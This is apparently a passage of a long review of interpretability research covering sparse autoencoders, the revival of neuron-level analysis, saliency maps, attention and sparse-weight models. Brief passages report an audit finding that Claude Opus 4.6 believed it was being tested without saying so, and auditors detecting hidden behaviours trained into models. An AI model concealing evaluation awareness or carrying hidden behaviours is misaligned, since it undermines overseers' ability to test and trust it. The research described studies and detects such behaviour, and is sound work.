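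The team gave up hope that a little more work would make models easy to read, kept SAEs as one tool among others, and moved to topics such as comparing different versions of a model. It also thought the field had invested in SAEs as though they would be transformative. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, an overview that lists the March 2025 post among critiques of the approach, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people work full-time on SAEs and related methods. With that many people still working on them, one team's departure was unlikely to leave a good idea untested.

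Smith and colleagues said they might return to SAE research if there were significant progress on the core problems or if they found an especially important and tractable direction within it. One of the core problems is *absorption*, in which a specialised feature activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because a separate snake feature already covers it. A researcher who relied on the broader feature would then wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the letter. Smith and colleagues also mentioned that weak activations often seem meaningless and that a dictionary may lack important concepts. They encouraged others to pick one known flaw, work out its cause and check that a proposed fix removes it.

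### Whether the tasks were fair

Some of the failures were nearly inevitable. As Peng and colleagues note, an SAE's copy loses some of the information in the original activations, so with plenty of labelled data an ordinary probe should outperform even a good SAE. Failures under those conditions are weak evidence against the method. The results with scarce data, noisy labels and unfamiliar prompts matter more, because researchers had a reason to expect SAEs to help in those cases.

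The harmful-intent task was also too easy. The ordinary probe scored 0.999, so the SAE probes had almost no room to do better. They did clearly worse, so the result is still informative, but a harder task would have given them a chance to win.

On balance, the tasks were fair tests of what SAE researchers hoped for in 2024. The DeepMind team chose its task because the team expected SAEs to do well on it, and a method that made models readable in general should have picked out something as important as harmful intent. The tasks were much weaker tests of whether SAEs are good for discovery, so researchers working on SAEs for that purpose had little reason to stop in March 2025.

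### What has happened since

The core problems remain largely unsolved. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues were encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together and seemed to reduce absorption. But Matryoshka SAEs were among the three types that recovered 7–9% of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data. They found a few more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested another new design on a small model and found that it was no better at concentrating a concept in a few features. In December 2025, the DeepMind team wrote that the error in SAEs' copies of a model's activations "shows no signs of going away".

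Progress should at least be easier to recognise now that developers have adopted the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues as a standard test for new SAEs, as in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026).

The other condition, that an important and tractable direction exists, comes closer to being met, though more for using SAEs than for improving them. Smith and Nanda themselves supervised *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which appeared five months after the decision. It applies SAEs to four kinds of text analysis, including finding how two datasets differ and spotting unexpected correlations. Peng and colleagues recommend this sort of work.

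Anthropic still used SAEs for safety work in 2026. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how researchers take transcripts in which a model behaved worryingly and look for active features, such as ones for distress or awareness of being tested. This is difficult because even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of which concern only grammar or particular words.

One experimental remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before training the SAE. In one example, a chatbot answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The active features in an ordinary SAE were mostly for digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE had one for wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge chose the averaged features as the better description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for telling one turn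 from nine others, with 74% accuracy against 95% for the ordinary features.

SAEs may not keep their advantage in discovery. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Like an SAE, this method needs no labelled concepts, but anyone can read its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs taught the company a great deal but that their output is still hard to interpret. When the company audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the new method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested and did not say so. AI agents using the method also beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. A team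 deciding whether to return to SAEs for discovery would have to compare them with this method as well as with linear probes.

The case for SAEs would also weaken if Cammarata is right to reject the early evidence for superposition, because researchers could then study a network's neurons without first separating their activity into features.

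## Individual neurons: set aside by 2023, taken up again by 2026

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular because most interpretability researchers had given up on reading networks one neuron at a time. The evidence for giving up accumulated between 2020 and 2023 and looked strong. Since late 2025, several groups have argued that neurons are fairly readable after all. If they are right, most of the field gave up on neurons too early. The question is still open, partly because the two sides often measure different things.

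### The case against neurons

The best-known example of a confusing neuron was one in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the same network that seemed to explain such neurons, and *Zoom In* described it the next year. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next. Cammarata and Olah interpreted this as the network storing the car signal across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. If that is right, the combination of features a neuron responds to is close to arbitrary, because many other combinations would have worked almost as well. In that case, nobody could make sense of the neurons without untangling them first.

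*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the other observations that led researchers away from studying individual neurons. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that the explanation of a neuron changes with the dataset. Researchers usually explain a neuron by collecting the passages that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. A neuron might seem to respond to one thing in encyclopedia articles and another in film reviews, and each explanation would convince someone who had seen only that collection.

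Two larger surveys followed in 2023. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, a person scored neurons from a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. A high score meant the rater had a confident, specific hypothesis about what activated the neuron, and the hypothesis fitted the words the neuron made more likely. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. SAE features from the same network had a median score of 12.

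In OpenAI's survey, a project that Cammarata started, GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations, wrote a short explanation, and then tried to predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, or 1.7%.

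In *Fact Finding* (2023), Google DeepMind researchers including Nanda tried and failed to trace, neuron by neuron, how a language model recalls facts. Recall seemed to involve many neurons at once.

Some evidence from 2023 was more favourable to studying individual neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used linear probes limited to a few neurons each to look for more than 100 features in seven language models. In early layers, the models represented many features by combinations of neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. In middle layers, some higher-level features seemed to have dedicated neurons. A few researchers kept working on neurons throughout this period.

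### Circuits made of neurons

The return to individual neurons began with better descriptions of them. By 2024 the research organisation Transluce had used language models to describe all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. These descriptions scored 0.61 on an automated quality measure, slightly better than the 0.55 scored by descriptions that people had written.

Transluce researchers then found a mistake in how people had been comparing neurons with SAEs. Most neurons in a language model sit in blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Each block first computes one activation for each of its neurons, about 14,000 in this Llama model. It then multiplies each activation by that neuron's *output vector*, a fixed list of numbers, and passes only the sum of the results to later layers.

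Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier studies had used the block's output, after the second step, as the "neurons" to compare with SAE features. Each number in that output mixes contributions from every neuron in the block, so the earlier comparisons had not tested neurons in the usual sense of the word.

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison with a standard test of grammar. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, a model should prefer "like" to "likes". The researchers estimated how much each unit contributed to the preference, kept the highest-scoring units as a circuit, and fixed all the others at their average values. They then measured two things:

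- *faithfulness*, the share of the model's preference that survives when only the circuit works normally
- *completeness*, the share that survives when everything except the circuit works normally.

A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. Switching from block outputs to neuron activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Replacing integrated gradients, the usual method for estimating each unit's contribution, with RelP closed this gap. Integrated gradients averages estimates taken at several points between two inputs, and the averages can be noisy. RelP substitutes linear approximations for the model's nonlinear steps and needs only one pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures.

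The same approach worked when the task was to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, which involves the unstated step of identifying the state. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that represented steps such as going from the city to its state, and changing those neurons' activations changed the answer.

These tasks are simple, and matching SAEs on them is a modest achievement given how poorly SAEs had done in earlier tests. But neurons have one clear advantage in that they are part of the model, so a circuit of neurons avoids the unexplained error left by an SAE's imperfect reconstruction of the model's activations.

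### How many jobs a neuron has

In October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that he and others had misread the original evidence. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He also says that no later neuron in the *Zoom In* circuit recovers the car signal from the dog neurons, so the network was not storing it there.

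Cammarata also tested superposition more directly. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have had many neurons that did this. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is good evidence against the old explanation of InceptionV1, but it is less clear how far it applies to language models. For example, the neuron that responded to HTTP requests and Korean text came from a very small language model.

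A neuron in a modern language model can have a positive or negative activation, and a negative activation subtracts the neuron's output vector instead of adding it. Cammarata therefore counts the two signs, or *poles*, separately. His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B is that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Under this method, a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one at each pole, counts as two poles with one job each.

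The 90% includes poles that also respond to related things, which Cammarata attributes to *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron that already responds to one thing starts responding to something similar, then to something similar to that. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final list looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't seen how it developed during training.

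In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and three colleagues, including Cammarata, tested neurons more systematically. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Such a model divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few experts. They identified three ways neurons could have proved unworkable and tested each.

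The first possibility was that single neurons rarely matter and only large clusters do. For each token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

A neuron might also respond to too many different things for any short description to cover. To check this, researchers traced which parts of the model drove each neuron and which parts used its output, then grouped these patterns into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

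The last worry was that descriptions might be too vague to predict anything. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them, and then tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used the description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- The researchers replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones that a language model had predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that could be undone.
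- A language model wrote text to match the description, and this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% score is the least impressive of these results, because even a partly wrong description can separate the passages that activate a neuron most strongly from random ones. The text-writing test is harder to pass by luck.

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, looked instead at what neurons add to the model's output. They used the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) had introduced in July. A Jacobian records how much a small change to each number in an earlier layer changes each number in the model's later activity. Averaging Jacobians over many positions in many texts gives a fixed translation from a layer's activations to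 words the model is disposed to say. Applied to a neuron's output vector, the lens lists the words that the neuron promotes.

Shone and Dunlap describe a Llama neuron that promotes "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. A researcher who saw only the activating passages might call this neuron polysemantic. Its automated description did not mention "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to another layer, which answers the worry that each layer represents concepts in its own way.

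The 1% figure depends on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues designed it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, which they think make up a small part of its processing. If a neuron has a second function elsewhere in that processing, the J-lens might miss it. The averages are also noisy. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that an improved version, the J++ lens, discards groups of activations that give poor readings and more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Repeating the count with the newer lens would be an easy check.

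| Study | Model | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | Small one-layer model | How well a person could explain the median neuron, from 0 to 14 | 0 |
| OpenAI's automated survey | GPT-2 | Neurons whose explanation captured over half of the variation in activity | 1.7% |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job, often with related side jobs | About 90% |
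| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Accuracy at telling activating passages from random text | 95% |
| Shone and Dunlap | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and others | Cases where a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different tests, so the rise does not show a fifty-fold improvement. The same neuron can fail OpenAI's test and pass Cammarata's. For example, he describes one that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. "The Titanic" is a reasonable name for what it mainly responds to, but a model predicting its activity from that name alone would get many of the weak activations wrong.

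### Objections to the revival

Much depends on whether weak activations matter. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages change with how weak an activation a researcher includes and with what counts as one thing. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that even the neurons most closely associated with a concept consistently responded to other concepts too, but different concepts tended to produce activations of different strengths, with little overlap. If so, a researcher who examines only the strongest activations will find that a neuron responds to fewer concepts than one who examines them all.

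Goodfire answers that weak activations have little effect, since the model works almost as well without them. How far this holds depends heavily on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Both figures are far above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept.

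The number of neurons needed also grew with model size, because larger Gemma models have many more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma model needed about 14,000 per token and the largest about 286,000. The number rose about sixfold across the Qwen3 models, 2.3-fold across OLMo and 1.4-fold across Granite. This growth makes it harder to read everything a large model does on each token. It matters less for a narrow question, which may require only a few hundred neurons, as in the grammar test.

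inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8% leaves out part of the model. Besides the experts chosen by the router, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. A more efficient rule, which ranks all the neurons together, needs 12%.

The router may also make an expert's neurons look more selective than they are, because they receive only the tokens that the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

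The problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues raised in 2021 also remains. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation is most valuable when it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so it matters which texts Goodfire used. The post calls for tests on nonsense, on prompts designed to get round safeguards, and on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. It also proposes, as a simple baseline, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

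Agents' descriptions of neurons also need to be compared with their descriptions of neurons in untrained networks, because agents might write equally plausible ones for random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns of the same problem with SAEs and probes.

Even accurate descriptions of neurons may not explain complicated behaviour. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes two critics of Cammarata's essay. Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks the underlying problems are as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, objects that it misleads the public about the state of the field. He estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the leading models. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because knowing what most parts respond to is much less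 than knowing how they work together. For example, Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact usually represent related concepts, so researchers can make sense of them one by one. But making a model get the fact wrong still usually requires changing many neurons.

Neurons also do worse than some of the baselines that beat SAEs. When Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, the neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The comparison is a little unfair, since the neurons needed no training or labels. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons helped auditors find hidden behaviours that had been trained into a model. They also helped to show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge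 instead of removing it. As with SAEs, neurons look more useful for finding out what a model is doing than for detecting something researchers can already label.

Some researchers doubt that single neurons are the right unit of analysis. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an older image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which the network's activity varies most. The components were easier to interpret and gave a more complete account of the network. AlexNet may have the sort of architectural problem that Cammarata found in InceptionV1, but that would need testing. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva take a middle position and build features from groups of neurons.

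The encouraging results are not all independent. Cammarata worked on both Goodfire studies, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in them. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The Transluce and Anthropic results come from other people using other methods, so they are more reassuring than a third Goodfire study would be. inneratom-ai has announced a study to test the 90% figure.

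### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The models changed between the two surveys of 2023, which covered a one-layer network and GPT-2, and Cammarata's estimate, which comes from a much larger and newer model. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* had already reported that larger models use fewer neurons to represent a feature on average, though not always. The retrained InceptionV1 is the best evidence that architecture matters, because size and data stayed the same.

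Researchers also had better tools. RelP and the J-lens did not exist in 2023, and the language models that write descriptions have improved a great deal. Flawed tools can make a neuron's activations seem less related than they are. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", and Cammarata's tool did not reveal the connection because it used only earlier text.

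The measures may have changed most. Researchers used to ask what activates a neuron anywhere in its range, and they now ask what its strong activations do to the rest of the model. The new question is reasonable if the goal is to explain the model's behaviour, but it is also easier to answer, so some of the improvement comes from using a less demanding measure.

Automating the experiments made it possible to study many neurons this way. In 2023, Anthropic relied on a human rater. Goodfire's agents can now form a hypothesis about a neuron, write text to test it, revise the description, and repeat the process for other neurons.

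Only two of the results separate these causes cleanly. Arora and colleagues changed the measure and then the tool on a single model, and found that the measure accounted for most of the difference. Cammarata's image experiment isolated the effect of architecture. Everything changed at once between the 1.7% and 90% results. Applying the 2026 methods to GPT-2 and the 2023 scoring to Qwen3-32B could be very informative. If most of GPT-2's neurons turned out to be readable with the newer methods, that would mean the models weren't the reason for the earlier poor results.

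### Whether leaving was a mistake

Most researchers had good reason to stop studying individual neurons in 2023. The strongest was the comparison in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where neurons scored 0 and SAE features scored 12 on the same network and scale. Someone choosing between the two methods that year would have been right to prefer SAEs, even though their later results were disappointing.

However, the evidence did not justify almost everyone leaving research on individual neurons. The finding about datasets and the two surveys all started from the texts that activated a neuron, so they were not three independent failures. Both surveys used models that were small even for the time. Superposition was the explanation that made the problem look permanent, and the evidence for it in a real network came from one published circuit.

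It is less clear what the field lost. A team that had stayed with neurons in 2023 would have lacked J-lens and RelP, and would have had much weaker language models to write its descriptions. Some of those tools came from people working on other directions. The team might well have spent two years producing more scores near zero. The best reason to keep a few people on neurons was that they would have noticed when better tools arrived.

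Researchers could also have run some easy checks. The simplest, already possible in 2020, was to look one layer beyond the *Zoom In* circuit for a neuron that recovered the car signal. The proposed explanation was that the network stored this signal, and they had all of the network's weights. Another obvious test was to look for a second circuit of the same kind.

For language models, the best candidate is Arora and colleagues' switch from block outputs to neuron activations. It changed the result by a factor of about 100, needed no human judgement about what counts as one concept, and worked even with integrated gradients, a method from 2017. Anyone comparing neurons with SAE features in circuits could have made the same switch by changing which values the code recorded.

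That check would not have changed the surveys' discouraging verdict on neurons, because the surveys did examine neurons themselves. Looking at what a neuron promotes would not have been enough on its own either, since Anthropic's rater took that into account and still gave the median neuron a 0. With the tools of 2023, researchers could have discovered that small circuits of neurons control some behaviours, but probably not that most neurons have a function people can name.

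## Saliency maps, attention and sparse architectures: three more histories

Like the study of individual neurons, research on saliency maps, attention weights and networks designed to be readable produced discouraging results early on. Researchers have resumed only part of the work in each direction.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the *gradient*, which is how much the score for the chosen class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps look noisy, so researchers developed variants that gave cleaner pictures. *Guided backpropagation*, for example, follows the gradient calculation backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero on the way. Its maps show crisp outlines. People hoped to use maps like these to debug models and reveal bias.

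Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these maps depended on what the network had learned. They made a map for a trained classifier, replaced its weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels and compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels. A method passes if its maps change substantially.

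Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions where the network's last convolutional layer supported the chosen class, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input gave mixed results. Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of their values, but the outline of a bird in the image stayed visible because both methods multiply by the image.

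Adebayo and colleagues later corrected the claim that guided backpropagation is completely unaffected by random weights. Randomising the lower layers distorts its maps, but the maps are still insensitive to the higher layers, which do most to determine the predicted class.

The problem also affected many other methods. *Layerwise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the score for a class, divides it among the neurons in the layer below according to their contributions, and repeats this down to the pixels. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that the most commonly used LRP rules also ignored the later layers. With one of these rules, an image's map for the class "Persian cat" was almost identical to its map for "King Charles spaniel".

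They also proved why this happens. The rule keeps only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches the form cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed lists of numbers. For any starting list v,

(cγᵀ)v = (γᵀv)c

The result is always a multiple of c, so the starting class can change only the map's overall strength or sign. This effect can appear within a few layers. If every layer uses the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the starting lists (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have no overlap, become (14, 13) and (13, 14) after three layers.

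This proof is stronger evidence against those rules than a failed test alone, because it identifies the cause. It also shows which rules avoid the problem. The basic LRP rule keeps negative contributions, and in simple networks it gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that the randomisation test may fail a correct map. Many test images contain one central object, and a map may be right to highlight it for the trained network even if the map for a random network highlights it too. They therefore pasted pairs of photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object that belonged to one of two groups. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, highlighting only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained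 one. This is compatible with its original failure, because training on the new task could also change the lower layers, which guided backpropagation does depend on.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a more damaging objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proving that maps made of random noise get excellent scores when researchers measure success by how much a map changes. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP also beat the gradient methods on a different test, in which researchers blur parts of an image and check whether the classifier's output changes most where the map predicts. Binder and colleagues also explained why a faithful map may change little. If the early layers barely respond to a smooth lake surface, the lake will remain unimportant whatever weights the later layers have.

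A good method can therefore fail the randomisation test and a useless one can pass, so the result is weaker evidence than it first seemed. Researchers have revised the test instead of dropping it. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version that reduces the influence of noise and another that avoids similarity scores. Vision researchers still make saliency maps, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the 2018 procedure to check a new kind of map.

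Researchers have meanwhile found a use for LRP in language models. *AttnLRP* (2024) extended it to attention layers, and *RelP* (2025) used it to build the method that later helped Arora and colleagues find small circuits of neurons.

In 2026, *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* applied LRP to the Jacobian lens, which translates a layer's activations into words. The original lens gives noisy readings in early layers, probably because errors build up as the calculation works backwards from the end of the model. The R-lens makes three changes to that calculation:

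- it treats the factor that rescales each layer's activations as a constant
- it treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number
- where the model multiplies two signals together, it splits the relevance equally between them.

It leaves the linear layers alone, so it keeps negative contributions and avoids the fault that Sixt and colleagues found.

Given a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens produced "Japan" at layer 2 and the original lens only at layer 14. On nearly every model, removing the R-lens's directions for such intermediate concepts also reduced accuracy more than removing the original lens's directions, although this test used only 30 questions. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models. Anthropic's J++ lens, released that October, adopted the same use of LRP.

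*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of methods like these to people using them to answer questions they were not designed for. Researchers had a similar disagreement about attention, but they could not agree on what question it was supposed to answer.

### Attention weights as explanations

An *attention* mechanism lets a language model draw on some words in a text more than others. It gives each word a weight, and the weights add up to one. These weights appear to show directly which words mattered, and researchers often illustrated their papers with sentences shaded by attention weight.

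Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged the use of attention weights as explanations in *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied models that classified texts, answered questions or judged whether one sentence followed from another. Most of these models read the text with a recurrent network, an older design than today's transformers, and had a single attention layer on top. If the attention weights explained the output, they should have agreed with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changed when the researchers deleted the word. The agreement was usually weak.

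In their best-known experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. They often succeeded. In a negative film review, moving the weight from "waste" to uninformative words did not change the predicted probability that the review was negative. They argued that if two very different sets of weights lead to the same prediction, neither can be the reason for it.

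Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the comparison with other importance measures convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, although a real model computes its weights with the same parameters it uses for everything else. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to give the same predictions as the originals with different attention. This worked, but when they gave the weights to a simple classifier that looked at each word separately, the original weights helped it more than the alternative ones.

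"Attention is not not Explanation" replaced the learned attention weights with equal weights for every word. On some datasets this hardly affected accuracy, so those datasets were unsuitable for testing whether attention explains anything.

The remaining disagreement was about what an explanation should provide. Jain and Wallace wanted the actual reason for the output, so they expected only one. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one. One plausible account may be enough for a doctor who wants to know which phrases in a patient's notes are worth rereading, but someone checking whether a model based its decision on a patient's race needs the real cause. More experiments with alternative weights could not have settled which standard was right.

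The result was a good reason to stop treating attention weights as causes, but not to stop studying attention. An attention head, one of many in a transformer, computes attention weights by comparing a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each available position. It then uses those weights to copy information, called a *value*, from those positions. The weights don't show what information is copied. In a deep model, each position also already contains information from other words, so a high weight on a word doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself mattered.

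Mechanistic interpretability researchers therefore began to study what heads copy and how intervening on them changes the model's answer. To intervene, they switch a head off or replace its output with its output on a different text. They found heads with recognisable functions, such as the *induction head*, which continues patterns from earlier in a text. Olah (2023) reports in *Interpretability Dreams* that the appearance of these heads during training can cause a visible bump in a model's learning curve. A 2022 study used interventions to explain how GPT-2 small chooses the right name to finish a sentence, and found a circuit that included more than two dozen heads.

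Attention itself remains hard to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic's circuit-tracing method did not fully explain why heads attend where they do. A follow-up traced interactions between queries and keys and made progress, but usually did not produce simple circuits.

### Networks built to be readable

Instead of trying to understand an ordinary network, researchers can train one that is easier to read. Anthropic tried this in 2022 with the *softmax linear unit*, or SoLU, a replacement for the function that determines each neuron's activation:

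SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to one. A neuron with a large value gets most of the total, which suppresses the others and discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons. In blind tests, people found more of the neurons in SoLU models easy to interpret.

However, SoLU on its own made the models worse at predicting text. The team restored the models' performance by adding a step that rescales the activations, but that step can make small values large again. The team suspected that this allowed small activations to carry some features, which would make those features harder to find than in an ordinary model.

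By 2023 Anthropic's researchers had a more general reason to give up on this approach. *Towards Monosemanticity* reports counterexamples that persuaded them that making activations sparse would not prevent polysemantic neurons. Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalises giving the correct next word a low probability. That penalty can favour polysemantic neurons even when only one neuron may be active at a time.

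A small calculation shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common contexts, each followed by a different word, and a model has one on-off neuron to tell them apart. If the neuron is on only for context A, the model can predict A's word with certainty, which lowers the loss there by ln 1,000, or 6.9. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model must divide its prediction between two words, but the loss still falls by ln 500, or 6.2, in each context, for a total of 12.4. The loss is lowest if the neuron is on for half of the contexts, which would make it highly polysemantic.

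Anthropic therefore turned to SAEs, which also had the advantage of working on existing models. But the argument covered only sparse activations and did not rule out other changes to a network's design. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 is another sign that design can matter more than the argument implies, at least for image classifiers.

In November 2025 OpenAI researchers took up the aim again by making the *weights* sparse. Leo Gao was first author of both this paper and OpenAI's 2024 work on large SAEs. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

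Each neuron then has only a few connections. A neuron generally needs extra connections from a limited supply to respond to a second, unrelated context, so the sharing that saved 12.4 in the example now has a drawback.

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform the task with the rest of the network fixed at its average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting text. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance.

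One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark. It has nine connections between 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another encodes which kind it is. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Attention is one step in this mechanism, which researchers can test from start to finish.

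A second circuit, with seven nodes and four connections, tracks how deeply lists are nested. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the list wrongly. The prediction was correct, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Confirming a new prediction in this way counts as progress by Lakatos's standard.

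With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes a model easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves on both counts, but sparse models still need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because AI chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and slow when the nonzero ones are scattered. Gao and colleagues think sparse models will probably never reach the frontier. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still described it as challenging to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

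The researchers therefore tried to use sparse models to understand ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

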